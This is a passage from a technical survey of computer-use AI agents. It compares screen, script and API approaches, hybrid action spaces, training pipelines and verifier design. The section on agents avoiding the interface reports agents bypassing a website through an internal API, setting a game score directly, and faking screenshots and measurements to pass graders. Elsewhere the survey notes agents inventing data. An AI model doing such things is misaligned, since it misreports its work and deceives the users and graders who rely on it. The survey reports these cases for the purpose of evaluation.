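The rule against direct edits kept the comparison controlled, but agents with a terminal can usually write scripts. Wei and colleagues had earlier allowed scripts on 343 tasks in 14 applications, choosing tasks that commands could plausibly do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 73.0% with the screen and 67.2% with commands and code. That gap of about 6 points compares with 24 for the same model in the matched study, but the task sets differ, so code may not fully explain the smaller gap. The agent with code took 141 seconds per task, compared with 622 for the agent using the screen.

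For business software with good APIs, the gap almost disappears. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 729 tasks in ServiceNow (IT requests), GitLab (software projects) and ERPNext (company records). One agent used a browser, and another used a terminal to call the APIs.

| Model | Browser | Cost per task | Terminal | Cost per task |
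|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.2% | $3.29 | 72.7% | $0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.9% | $3.97 | 78.7% | $1.22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.4% | $0.43 | 73.5% | $0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.9% | $0.69 | 77.5% | $0.09 |

The researchers work for ServiceNow, and most of the tasks need only a handful of API calls. Still, the result fits the matched study, because a third agent, limited to ready-made MCP tools, did far worse, passing 32.9% of the tasks with Sonnet. The ServiceNow tools lacked an operation that 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks required. When the researchers replaced the ready-made tools with one that could send any API request, Sonnet passed 73.5%, slightly more than with a terminal.

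Even a large API doesn't cover every feature. In ServiceNow, an administrator can act as another user with two clicks in the browser. The terminal agent found what looked like the right API address and got a reply indicating success, but nothing changed because the feature depends on cookies in the browser session. Across the four models, the browser agent succeeded at this task in 95% of attempts and the terminal agent in none.

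### An earlier comparison on websites

*Beyond Browsing* (Song, Xu et al., 2024) had already found that results depend on what an API covers. In its tests on WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of websites, GPT-4o completed 14.8% of tasks by browsing, 29.2% by calling APIs from code, and 38.9% when it could do both.

One task was to count a user's contributions to a GitLab project. The browsing agent scrolled through the history until it had used all 15 steps, then answered zero. The API agent solved it with three lines of code. GitLab's API had 988 operations, and the API agent completed 43.9% of the GitLab tasks, against 12.8% for the browsing agent. On a copy of the forum Reddit with only 18 operations, the API agent completed 9.4% of the tasks. After the researchers added 13 operations, including one for voting on posts, it completed 18.9%. They also examined 100 tasks from the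 whole test and found half impossible through the APIs alone.

The browsing agent was a weak baseline, since web agents from other teams had reached about 36% on the same test. The study is therefore stronger evidence that API coverage matters than that APIs outperform browsing.

The newer *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (Steiner, Peeters and Bizer, 2025) tested four models in four simulated online shops. Agents completed 57% of tasks by browsing and 62% through MCP, and the average time fell from 291 seconds to 62. The MCP agents also used a different search engine, which matched products by meaning, so the interface may not account for all of the improvement.

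### Illustration: correcting a name in 200 records

Suppose a purchasing program contains 200 records in which the supplier Halden Paper is misspelled as "Haldan Paper". On the screen, each correction takes six actions: open the record, click the name field, select the text, type the new name, save, and return to the list. The counts below are invented and leave out scrolling and mistakes.

| Route | Work done | Steps for the model |
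|---|---|---|
| Clicking, one action per step | 200 × 6 = 1,200 actions | 1,200 |
| Clicking, one batch per record | 1,200 actions | 200 |
| Script that edits the data file | One pass through the file | 4 |
| API, one request per step | 1 search, 200 updates, 1 check | 202 |
| API called from a script | The same 202 requests | 3 |

An agent that clicks through records can make a mistake on each one, such as skipping it or typing into the wrong field. If the agent gets each record right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all 200 right in $0.99^{200} \approx 13\%$ of attempts. At 99.9%, that rises to about 82%. An agent that looks at each record before changing it needs more steps, but it may notice a record that belongs to a different company.

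The script inspects the file, lists the matching records, changes them and checks the result, and it would need only the same four steps for 20,000 records. However, one bad rule affects every record at once. If the script replaces the text wherever it occurs, it also renames "Haldan Paper Recycling", which may be a separate company that spells its name that way. If it looks only for an exact match, it misses "HALDAN PAPER". Editing the file directly can also bypass the program's checks, and if the program is open, it may later overwrite the file with its old copy.

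With an API, the server can reject invalid changes. But if the connection fails after 137 updates, 63 records still have the old name, and the agent has to work out which ones. The API might also not let the agent change the supplier's name.

For a single record, clicking in one batch takes one step and the script takes four, so the script takes fewer steps only when there are five or more records. Some programs also have a bulk edit function, which would reduce the clicking to a few actions.

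Screen agents may struggle more with combining information from many entries than with repeating an action. In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), command agents beat screen agents on 45 phone tasks chosen to favour commands. The lead was smallest, about 30 percentage points, for making the same change to many items, because screen agents can eventually finish these tasks by tapping repeatedly. It was about 52 points for tasks that require combining information from many entries, such as finding the three largest categories of spending. The command agents used stronger general models, so how the lead varies between kinds of task is more informative than its overall size.

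### Results that someone has to look at

A script can check that a slide has the right text in the right font much more easily than it can tell whether the slide looks crowded. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 skilled workers with four agent systems on 16 tasks. The agents wrote programs for almost everything, including design work that people did visually, and generally produced lower-quality work. These 2025 agents also invented data, so the programming approach wasn't the only cause of the lower quality.

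Some mistakes are also hard to see on the screen. Wei and colleagues describe an agent typing two entries into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells. The result looks almost right in a screenshot, but a program that reads the cells finds the mistake at once.

The comparisons above probably understate the value of using the screen for visual work, because they use programs to check the results. Wei and colleagues left 17 tasks out of their collection because a program couldn't reliably check every requirement, such as whether an arrow in a diagram visibly connects the right two boxes.

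## Agents that mix screen actions, code and tools

Suppose a website starts returning errors. The problem shows up as a spike on a monitoring dashboard, the fix is a line in a configuration file, and someone has to look at the dashboard again to see whether the spike has gone. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WeaveBench*, use this job as an example of work that requires both the screen and the command line. An agent for such work needs a hybrid action space, which Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Helix*, write as a union:

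$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{hybrid}} = \mathcal{A}_{\text{GUI}} \cup \mathcal{A}_{\text{code}} \cup \mathcal{A}_{\text{meta}}$$

Agents that mix screen actions, code and tools can use screen actions such as clicking and typing, run Python and shell scripts, and take control actions such as ending the run. Some harnesses also add predefined tools.

Giving an agent more kinds of actions can make it perform worse, although an ideal agent would ignore any that didn't help. In *HybridCUA*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave four existing agents command-line access, and each scored between 2.5 and 11.5 percentage points lower on OSWorld. The small open model Qwen3.5-9B fell from 38.8% to 18.4%.

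Yang and colleagues got less uniform results. Adding code lowered the score of one version of Qwen3-VL-32B by 1.5 points but raised another version's by 3.8. It made no difference to the score of Qwen3.5-27B, one of the four agents that did worse with code in the other study. On WindowsAgentArena, a set of Windows tasks, adding code raised that model's score from 40.8% to 56.4%. Whether adding code hurts performance evidently depends on the model, the harness and the operating system.

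### Three ways to combine the actions

*CoAct-1* (Song, Dai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among three agents. An Orchestrator plans and hands out subtasks but does not operate the computer. A Programmer writes scripts, reads their output and revises them for up to 20 rounds. A GUI Operator clicks and types for up to 25 steps. When either worker finishes, another model summarises what it did, and the Orchestrator receives the summary with a new screenshot. The harness then clears the worker's memory. Each worker can concentrate on a short task, but a detail that the summary omits, such as an unsaved change, may never reach the next worker.

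OS-Helix uses one model for both screen actions and code. At each step, the model picks one of 14 actions, including `left_click`, `scroll`, `terminate` and `code`. If it picks `code`, the harness runs the script in a new process and adds the output to the same context that holds the screenshots. No information has to pass through a summary, but the model needs to be good at both operating a screen and writing code.

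In HybridCUA, the model issues even its clicks through the command line. Apart from a few control actions, its only action is `bash`, which runs a shell command. To use the mouse or keyboard, the model writes a short Python program inside that command. In one recorded run, the agent closed a menu in a word processor and checked the saved essay's formatting in a single step. A simplified version might look like this:

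```bash
python3 <<'PY'
import pyautogui
pyautogui.press("esc")
PY
python3 check_spacing.py essay.docx
```

Chen and colleagues tested whether this format matters by training two copies of Qwen3.5-9B on the same demonstrations. The copy with separate tools for the screen and the shell completed 38.8% of OSWorld tasks. The copy with the single `bash` action completed 46.0% but took more steps (19.8 against 16.8).

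The code tool that OpenAI recommends for GPT-6 Astra over its structured computer tool works in a similar way. A script can contain loops and conditions, so the program can make small decisions between clicks. For example, this script ticks whichever of 12 checkboxes are still empty:

```python
for row in range(12):
    y = 210 + 32 * row
    if pyautogui.pixelMatchesColor(88, y, (255, 255, 255)):
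        pyautogui.click(88, y)
display(pyautogui.screenshot())
```

With the structured tool, the model would have to work out from a screenshot which boxes are empty and write out every click. The last line of the script requests a screenshot because the model doesn't otherwise receive one with the code tool. If a white pop-up covers the list, the script may click on the pop-up 12 times before the model sees it.

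### How much mixing helps

Papers on hybrid agents usually report large gains. The table shows four examples. The tests used different versions and settings of OSWorld, so the rows aren't comparable.

| System | Baseline | Tasks completed or score | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoAct-1 | GTA-1, a screen agent | 53.1% → 60.8% | 15 → 10.2 |
| OS-Helix | Its base model, with screen and code | 46.5% → 66.4% | Fewer |
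| HybridCUA | Its base model, with the screen only | 38.8% → 53.6% | 31.6 → 14.0 |
| Hybrid Computer Use, with GPT-5.4 | CUA Driver, another mixed interface | 62.3% → 65.6% | 40.7 → 28.6 |

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of mixing. CoAct-1 and GTA-1 use different models for the screen work, and the strongest screen agent in the paper, Agent S2.5, reached 56.0%. Yang and colleagues cite later leaderboard results in which both systems used GPT-5, and GTA-1 scored 63.4% to CoAct-1's 59.9%. The base model for OS-Helix could already use code, so OS-Helix's gain came from training. The baseline for Hybrid Computer Use could also use the screen, the interface tree and code, so that row compares two designs for a mixed interface.

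HybridCUA provides the cleanest test of whether mixing helps. Chen and colleagues trained a second copy of the same model to use only the screen, with a comparable set of demonstrations and the same practice tasks. The screen-only copy completed 50.4% of the OSWorld tasks in an average of 22.1 steps, while the hybrid copy completed 53.6% in 14.0. Mixing therefore cut the number of steps by more than a third. It also raised the completion rate by about 3 percentage points, but that is only about a dozen tasks, so the reduction in steps is the more convincing result.

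Yang and colleagues tested OS-Helix before its final round of training and found that its success rate fell from 62.8% to 52.1% when it couldn't use code. The drop probably overstates the value of code, because the model had learned to rely on it. In another experiment, they trained two copies of the model on 10,000 examples each and let both use code in the test. The copy trained on mixed examples succeeded 60.6% of the time, compared with 57.6% for the copy trained only on screen examples.

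More code isn't always better. When one method of further training raised the share of code actions from 28% to 40%, success fell by 2.3 points.

In Hybrid Computer Use, removing the screen or the interface tree had little effect on GPT-5.4's score, but the agent needed 12% more steps without the screen and 16% more without the tree. Wang and colleagues didn't remove code in this experiment. On the longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra earned an average partial score of 72.4% with their interface and 68.8% with CUA Driver. It made 30% fewer tool calls with their interface, at about the same cost.

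OSWorld may be poorly suited to measuring the benefits of mixing screen actions with code and tools. Li and colleagues report that on its tasks, a command agent that couldn't see the screen was about as accurate as a screen agent using the same model, and took half as many steps.

### Whether agents use the tools they are offered

*OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) added predefined MCP tools to OSWorld and identified which tasks benefit from them. Its "tool invocation rate" measures whether an agent uses tools in the right places, so an agent that calls them at every opportunity doesn't get a high rate. Most models completed more tasks with the tools, and those with higher invocation rates generally did better. With a limit of 15 steps, Qwen3-VL completed 31.3% of tasks with the tools, 5.9 points more than without them, but its invocation rate was only 24.5%.

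The correlation doesn't show that using tools more would improve a given model, since more capable models may be better at both choosing tools and finishing tasks. HybridCUA, which learned to use a shell, later completed 47.1% of the OSWorld-MCP tasks. *ToolCUA* (2026), a similarly sized model trained to use tools like those in OSWorld-MCP, completed 46.8%. Skill in choosing between the screen and another channel seems to carry over to some extent from a shell to other tools.

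WeaveBench is a benchmark of 114 tasks that each require both screen actions and code or commands. In one, the agent has to play a desktop game to find a bug and then fix the source code. The best attempts had a median of 76 tool calls and 16 switches between the two kinds of action. Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code did best, passing 41.2% of the tasks. No model passed more than 1.8% with only the screen or 3.5% with only commands.

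These last two figures mostly confirm that Li and colleagues built tasks that need both channels. They don't show how much ordinary office work needs both. The screen-only runs also failed because the screenshots filled the model's context before it finished the task.

Scores depended heavily on the harness. Opus 4.7 passed 13.2% of the tasks in Codex CLI, less than a third of its score in Claude Code. GPT-5.5 did better in Codex CLI, where it passed 35.1%, than in Claude Code, where it passed 14.9%. A model that has learned to mix actions in one company's harness may do it badly in another's.

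### Choosing when to switch

Agents that switch well between channels tend to use each for what it does best. In one OS-Helix run, the agent looked at an open lecture file in the browser, worked out the pattern in its web address, and used a script to download the files for the remaining weeks. In another, it created a chart with code, saw on the screen that one of the two data series was missing, and repaired the chart with code. Yang and colleagues examined 30 runs on tasks that involved several applications, and in 22 of them the agent used one channel to check or repair work done through the other.

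HybridCUA learned a similar pattern. It used commands for 98% of its steps when checking results and 86% when editing content, but used the screen for 58% of its steps when adjusting positions and layout. These choices are sensible, though neither study shows that the agents switched at the best times.

Written instructions can help a model that has had no special training. When GPT-5.4 had the instructions that come with Hybrid Computer Use, the harness rejected 1.4% of its screen and interface-tree calls for badly formed arguments, down from 17.4% without them.

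### When the window and the file disagree

Switching is risky when a document is open, because the program's window and the file on disk can hold different versions. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that had to make two changes to a presentation. It made change A on the screen without saving, then made change B with a script that edited the file on disk:

| Event | Version in the window | Version on disk |
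|---|---|---|
| The agent makes change A on the screen | A | Original |
| The script makes change B and saves the file | A | B |
| The agent closes the window and chooses "Don't Save" | Closed | B |

The agent assumed that the script had saved everything, so it lost change A. Choosing "Save" would normally have overwritten the file with the window's version and lost change B instead. To keep both changes, the agent needed to save in the window before running the script, then reload the file before doing anything else on the screen.

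A script can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the open document through the program itself. In one of HybridCUA's training examples, the agent uses LibreOffice's scripting interface to change the backgrounds of two slides. It then saves the presentation and compares the open document with the saved file.

Screen positions can also become outdated when an agent switches channels. If it takes a screenshot, opens a dialog through the interface tree and then clicks a position from the screenshot, the click may land on the dialog. Before such a click, the harness in Hybrid Computer Use checks whether the visible windows, their order or the active window have changed since the last screenshot. If they have, it blocks the click and returns a new screenshot.

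Neither this check nor the earlier one for replaced controls would stop a script from editing a file open in a window. Scrolling and other changes inside a window can also happen without affecting how the windows are arranged.

The conversation can also stop matching the state of the computer. OpenAI warns that continuing a conversation with the model doesn't restore the browser session, the login or a script's variables. After a restart, the model's context may still describe a logged-in browser that no longer exists.

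### How models divided their work on OSWorld 2.0

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) examined how models approached 108 long tasks when they could use either the screen or code. GPT-5.5 used 78% of its action budget for code, API calls and file operations. Claude Opus 4.7 used about 37% for these and about the same for screen actions.

The two styles failed differently on a task with a purchase-order workbook. GPT-5.5 edited the workbook file directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. Opus 4.7 kept the workbook intact but missed an approval in another application.

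XLANG Lab calls these profiles descriptive because each model had only one run and differences in strategy can't be separated from differences in ability. The models also used different action formats. The Claude models used Anthropic's computer-use tool, while GPT-5.5 wrote PyAutoGUI code even for its clicks, which may have encouraged it to program.

MiniMax M3 switched back and forth between the two styles most often, and 45% of its runs scored zero, compared with 19% for GPT-5.5 and 31% for Opus 4.7. XLANG Lab suggests that this switching is itself a failure mode, but a weaker model may also switch more because its attempts keep failing.

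Four models also favored different methods when Wang and colleagues gave them the same interface. Of the calls that didn't go through code, GPT-5.4 made 80% through the interface tree, while Claude Opus 5.5 made 94% through the screen.

### Do agents avoid the interface?

Steelman Labs considers the main flaw of current agents to be that they avoid graphical interfaces. It cites an OSWorld 2.0 task in which GPT-5.5 had to book a hotel suite. The agent read the website's source code, found the address of an internal API and sent the reservation there. In another task, Opus 4.7 had to play a game but instead tried to set the stored score to 150 through an API.

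Steelman Labs argues that reverse-engineering a website is harder than the click it replaces, and can have side effects because nobody designed the software to be used that way. It believes agents resort to code because they are bad at using interfaces. The company says agents bypassed the visible interface in most of the tasks, but XLANG Lab found in its own audit that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 did so in about a third of their 216 attempts.

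Wang and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, arguing that limiting an agent to screenshots and a mouse forces it to work like a person even when the computer offers more direct ways to do the task. The earlier comparison on business software supports this view, because terminal agents generally matched browser agents at a much lower cost.

Whether an agent can acceptably bypass the screen depends on what the user wanted. Someone who needs a hotel room may not care how the agent booked it, unless the page would have shown a warning or a cancellation fee that the API doesn't return. If the task is to play a game, setting the score directly is cheating. Agents can also fake the evidence that they used the screen. WeaveBench's grader checks for shortcuts such as fabricated screenshots and invented measurements. GPT-5.5 would have passed 53.5% of the tasks if judged only by its final results,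 but it passed 33.3% when the grader also examined how it had worked.

Some evidence suggests that learning to use code weakens agents' ability to use the screen. After training on the OS-Helix examples, Qwen3-VL-32B's score on a test of finding controls fell from 61.4% to 57.2%. But weak screen skills can't fully explain why agents prefer code, because the copy of HybridCUA's model that learned only screen actions scored within about 3 points of the hybrid copy. Agents may often prefer code because it saves steps.

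The harness can also make an agent use the screen less. All four models in Wang and colleagues' comparison made a larger share of their calls to the desktop with Hybrid Computer Use than with CUA Driver, and all four scored higher. On the tasks where Claude Opus 5.5 used the desktop with Hybrid Computer Use but not with CUA Driver, it scored 7.6 points higher with Hybrid Computer Use but took 53% more steps. Wang and colleagues grouped these tasks after seeing what the agent did, so this isn't a controlled test. The results suggest that some agents avoid the desktop because their tools make it awkward to use, and that they fail tasks they could have completed as a result.

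## How models are trained to operate computers

Whether an agent uses the mouse or writes a script depends partly on its harness and partly on its model's training. Developers usually train the model in four stages. It first learns from general text and images, then imitates recordings of people using computers. Next, it imitates good attempts by other models or by earlier versions of itself. Finally, it practises on live virtual machines (computers simulated in software, which developers can copy and reset), where a verifier scores each attempt by its result. Developers often repeat the later stages and mix their data, so the stages can overlap.

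### What general training provides

A general model can already choose many of the right actions on a computer. *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a general model from Alibaba, on screenshots from recorded human sessions. The model chose an acceptable next action 67.0% of the time, but working on its own it completed only 5.0% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a repaired version of OSWorld.

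Part of this gap arises because the first test uses a recorded session. After each answer, the test moves to the next step the person took, so the model never has to deal with its own mistakes. On a live computer, one wrong click can open an unexpected window, and the agent has to continue from there.

Some developers add material about computers to the general stage of training. According to the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), ByteDance, the company that created TikTok, trained its agent model UI-TARS-2 at this stage on software tutorials, instructional videos and demonstrations, mixed with a much larger amount of general data such as chat and reasoning.

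### Recordings of people at work

In the imitation stage, developers adjust the model so that it gives a higher probability to the actions people took. If $a_t$ is the person's action at step $t$ and $c_t$ is the context at that point, training looks for the model settings $\theta$ that maximise

$$\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid c_t).$$

Wang and colleagues collected such data with a program that ran in the background on people's own computers and recorded the screen, the mouse and keyboard signals, and the accessibility tree. The researchers suggested about 200 applications and websites, asked for tasks of more than 15 steps and rejected any with fewer than five. They collected 22,625 tasks, averaging 18.6 steps. About half came from Windows and the rest from macOS and Ubuntu, a version of Linux.

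One task can produce thousands of mouse and keyboard signals, so software merged them into actions such as "click here" or "type this text". The researchers also matched each action with a screenshot. For clicks, they used a frame from before the pointer began to move. A frame from just before the click would show the pointer already on the button, and the model could learn to click wherever the pointer was.

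A model trained on these screenshots and actions alone completed 4.4% of OSWorld tasks. The recordings show what people did but not why, so Wang and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write the missing reasoning. For each step, Claude first compared the screenshots before and after the action and flagged any mistake. It then wrote a train of thought leading to the recorded action, guided by a red mark at the click position. Mistaken steps stayed in the history, but the model being trained wasn't trained to imitate them, so it could learn to notice and repair errors without learning to make them.

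On a small model, this reflective reasoning raised the OSWorld score from 11.5% to 15.3%. The 11.5% version already had simpler written reasoning, so the experiment measures only the added benefit of the more detailed kind.

ByteDance also tried adding reasoning to finished recordings, but gave up after a pilot study because it was nearly impossible to reconstruct what people had been thinking. Instead, it had people think aloud while they worked and used a language model to clean up the transcripts. Some of these people were experts, and others were beginners who had to work by trial and error. The two teams used different models and data, so their results don't show which method is better.

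A small OpenCUA model performed better when trained on more recordings. It completed 9.8% of OSWorld tasks after training on 7,000 Ubuntu recordings, and 18.5% after training on 10,000 from Ubuntu and 17,000 from Windows and macOS. OSWorld's tasks run on Ubuntu, which suggests that much of what the model learned from the other systems carried over.

The largest OpenCUA model scored 45.0% on OSWorld-Verified, up from 5.0% for the general model it was built on. Its training data included 8,000 attempts generated with OpenAI's o3 model as well as human recordings, so the recordings don't account for the whole gain.

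### Imitating selected attempts

An agent makes different mistakes than people do, so it gets into situations that recordings of people using computers mostly don't cover. ByteDance collected data on these situations by having people supervise UI-TARS-2 during live attempts at tasks. At each step, the current version of the model proposed actions with its reasoning, and the person either accepted one or wrote a better one.

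A cheaper method is to have the model attempt tasks many times on its own and keep the good attempts as training examples. Wang and colleagues found that a small OpenCUA model completed 18.4% of OSWorld tasks in a single attempt, but 39.2% at least once in 16 attempts. The model can learn from its successful attempts how to do tasks it usually fails. In ByteDance's system, attempts that pass a quality check go into the imitation data, and the rest go into the data for the general training stage. The improved model then generates the next batch of attempts.

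Discarding a 40-step attempt because of one bad step also discards many useful steps. For Alibaba's Qwen-UI-Agent, another model judges individual steps and keeps the useful stretches for training, including those in which the agent recovers from an error. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) found that this worked at least as well as training only on complete attempts that a verifier had passed.

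### Practice with a verifier

In reinforcement learning, a complete attempt at a task is called a rollout. The harness starts a virtual machine in a prepared state and gives the model a task, such as renaming a file. The model works until it signals that it has finished or reaches the step limit. The verifier then checks the file's name and returns a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

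A common training method compares several rollouts of the same task. If $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $\bar r$ the group's average and $\sigma$ its standard deviation, the group-relative advantage is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}.$$

Training makes the actions in rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those in rollouts with a negative advantage less likely. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Master*, use eight rollouts per task. Suppose two of the eight succeed. The average reward is $2/8 = 0.25$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each success gets $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$ and each failure gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$. Other results give these values:

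| Successes out of eight | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

A rare success strongly affects the model, but the model learns nothing from a group in which every rollout succeeds or every rollout fails. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, a group of eight rollouts contains both outcomes with probability $1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$. That is about 90% for a task the model completes 25% of the time and about 8% for one it completes 1% of the time.

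Alibaba therefore spends most of its computing on tasks of medium difficulty. It keeps trying the hardest ones with a small amount of computing and moves them into full training once the model begins to succeed. It also occasionally returns to mastered tasks in case the model has become worse at them.

### One reward for a long task

Suppose an agent does 89 steps of a task correctly, then fails because it closes a document without saving at step 90. The group-relative method gives every step the same negative advantage, including the 89 correct ones. Over many rollouts, the correct steps should also appear in successful attempts, but long rollouts are slow and expensive, and successes are rare on hard tasks.

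ByteDance used a different algorithm for UI-TARS-2, called proximal policy optimization (PPO). It trains a second model, the value model, to predict the final reward from any point in a rollout. If the prediction falls from 0.6 to 0.1 when the agent closes the document, that step gets most of the blame. In simplified form, the advantage at token $t$ is

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\delta_{t+2} + \cdots,$$

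where $\delta_t$ is the change in the prediction at that token and $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, controls how much later changes count. A fixed $\lambda$ suits some lengths better than others. ByteDance sets $\lambda = 1 - 1/(0.05\,l)$ for an output of $l$ tokens, which makes later changes count over roughly 5% of the output. That is about 50 tokens out of 1,000, or 500 out of 10,000.

An untrained value model's estimates of which actions caused a failure would be almost random. ByteDance therefore trained the value model first, on rollouts from a fixed version of the agent, until its predictions were reliable. It also limited how much a single update could change the agent, but set a looser limit on increases in the probability of unlikely actions so that the agent would keep exploring.

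A few very long rollouts can also hold up all the others. ByteDance ran several thousand virtual machines and started each update as soon as enough rollouts had finished, while the rest continued.

Reinforcement learning raised UI-TARS-2's score on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on real websites, from 83.7% to 88.2%. The finished model completed 47.5% of OSWorld tasks in September 2025.

Alibaba added a training stage that rewards individual actions. The model gets credit for choosing the right kind of action and for details such as clicking close to the target, and it loses credit for repeating itself. Its score rose from 72.9% to 82.4% on a test of situations where agents tend to get stuck in a loop. A reasonable-looking action can still cause trouble 50 steps later, so Alibaba then trains the model on whole tasks. Afterward, according to the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*, the agent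 checked its results more often and wrongly declared success less often.

### Producing tasks, machines and verifiers

Every practice task needs an instruction, a computer in a suitable starting state and a verifier. People wrote OSWorld's 369 tasks by hand, but reinforcement learning can use thousands, so developers now have models produce most practice tasks.

For Qwen-UI-Agent, coding agents study the programs on a virtual machine and learn how to fill them with invented data. For example, they might simulate the computer or phone of a doctoral student preparing a paper, with emails, files, photos and calendar entries that are consistent with each other. A language model writes tasks for this setting, and another removes the impossible ones. Coding agents then write the verifiers and test them on attempts by several models. This process produced about 10,000 tasks with working verifiers.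 Alibaba can run up to 10,000 virtual environments at once.

*OS-Wizard* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) focuses on specialist software, which general models often don't know how to use. The system gives models the software's tutorials and lets them explore. It tries up to ten different actions from the opening screen, then up to seven from each result, then up to four, and finally follows single paths to the end. It saves copies of the machine at promising points so it can return to them without repeating all the earlier steps.

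The models can also send commands directly to the software. In the molecular viewer ChimeraX, one command does a job that takes ten mouse and keyboard actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol judges whether each task is complete. Liu and colleagues collected 10,919 trajectories this way, averaging about five steps each, and used them only for imitation learning.

The CUA-Master system starts with tutorial videos from YouTube, TikTok and Bilibili. It compares the narration with changes on the screen to work out what the presenter did, then breaks the work into small reusable operations. Each operation has its own starting conditions and check, so the system can combine operations into longer tasks and their checks into a verifier.

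Yu and colleagues trained their model on about 115,000 tasks in three rounds of imitation, then used reinforcement learning on about 12,000. If an attempt at a task goes wrong, their system restores the machine to a point before the error, gives the model a hint about the problem and lets it continue. This raised the share of successful attempts from 14.6% to 49.8% on tasks with 40 operations across three applications.

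All three projects trained versions of the same general model, Qwen3.5-27B:

| System | Test | Starting model | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-UI-Agent | WebArena (websites) | 41.5% | 73.6% |
| Qwen-UI-Agent | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 41.1% | 50.1% |
| OS-Wizard | ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 5.9% | 64.1% |
| OS-Wizard | OSWorld | 39.1% | 42.9% |
| CUA-Master | OSWorld-Verified | 54.6% | 80.2% |
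| CUA-Master | OSWorld 2.0 (average score) | 0.8% | 36.9% |

The starting scores depend heavily on the test setup. The same model scored 39.1% on OSWorld in one project and 54.6% on the repaired version of OSWorld in another, so the gains can't be compared between systems. Alibaba corrected faulty answers and checks in WebArena before testing its agent, but it doesn't list the starting model's 41.5% among the scores it measured under the same conditions. The corrections may therefore account for some of the gain.

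OS-Wizard's gains are largest on the kind of software it was built for. On ScienceBoard, its model beat the reported human score (59.8%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (42.6%), one of the models that collected its training data. The model probably did this well because the collecting models had tutorials to follow and the researchers kept only attempts that passed their checks. Training on a mixed set that included direct commands led to a score of 55.0%, compared with 26.6% for an equal amount of data without them. The second set may also have covered different tasks, so the commands may not explain the whole difference.

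The final round of reinforcement learning raised CUA-Master's score on OSWorld 2.0, which has long tasks, by roughly 15 points. But Qwen3.8-27B, a newer general model of the same size, scored about as well as CUA-Master on both OSWorld tests (81.2% and 36.5%). A better starting model can evidently make up for a lot of specialist training, although Qwen3.8's own training may have included similar practice.

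### When the verifier is wrong

A faulty verifier produces wrong scores in a benchmark, and in training those scores change what the model does. Alibaba found that this could happen in terminal tasks, because some verifiers inspect the state of the terminal and Qwen-UI-Agent can run commands without opening a terminal window. Such commands don't normally appear in the shell history, the list of commands a user has entered, so a verifier could reject a correct solution. Alibaba's harness therefore adds them to the history.

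Suppose nobody had noticed the verifier's fault, and four of eight rollouts solved a task, three by direct command and one by typing in a terminal window. With a correct verifier, all four would get an advantage of +1. The faulty verifier would count only the terminal-window solution as a success, so that rollout would get +2.65, while the three that used direct commands would get −0.38, the same as the failures. After enough such updates, the model would learn to avoid direct commands even though they work.

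This example is hypothetical because Alibaba fixed the problem. The team also found wrong reference answers in WebArena, and an agent trained against those would be rewarded for giving the wrong answer.

Verifiers can also accept runs that should fail. On WeaveBench, more than a third of GPT-5.5's apparent successes failed once the grader also checked for shortcuts. Training on final results alone would have rewarded all of those runs.

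Some tasks have no simple test of success, so developers use a model to judge the attempts. For open-ended web tasks, ByteDance trained UI-TARS-2 to score its own attempts from the text of the whole run and the last five screenshots. A model that misreads a page may make a mistake and then score the mistake as a success. Even careful judging can still be wrong. When Alibaba tested agents on real phones, five models voted on each attempt, and their verdict matched that of human experts in 92.8% of 666 cases.

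### What the leading laboratories have disclosed

Wang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the developers of the most capable systems kept critical details private, including their training data, model designs and development processes. Anthropic's 2024 account of training its first computer-use model on a few simple programs leaves out how many examples the company used, where they came from and how it scored practice attempts. The model it describes is also now two years old.

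ByteDance and Alibaba have published much more about their algorithms, rewards and virtual machines, though Alibaba's comparison tables list ByteDance's UI-TARS-2 as closed-source. The OpenCUA team released its recording tool, data, code and models, so other researchers can check and repeat its work.

Even the open projects depend on closed models. Claude wrote the reasoning in OpenCUA's training data, and GPT-5.6 Sol helped collect and check OS-Wizard's data. Yu and colleagues found that stronger models produced more useful training data, and that a model preparing its own data improved relatively little. Some of the skill in openly published agents therefore comes from training that OpenAI and Anthropic haven't described.

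## How computer use is measured, and how well agents do

Most tests of computer use inspect the computer after the agent has finished. Suppose the task is to set the first two paragraphs of an essay to double line spacing and save the file. When the agent stops, the verifier opens the saved file and runs a few lines like these:

```python
from docx import Document

paragraphs = [p for p in Document("essay.docx").paragraphs if p.text.strip()]
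passed = all(p.paragraph_format.line_spacing == 2.0 for p in paragraphs[:2])
```

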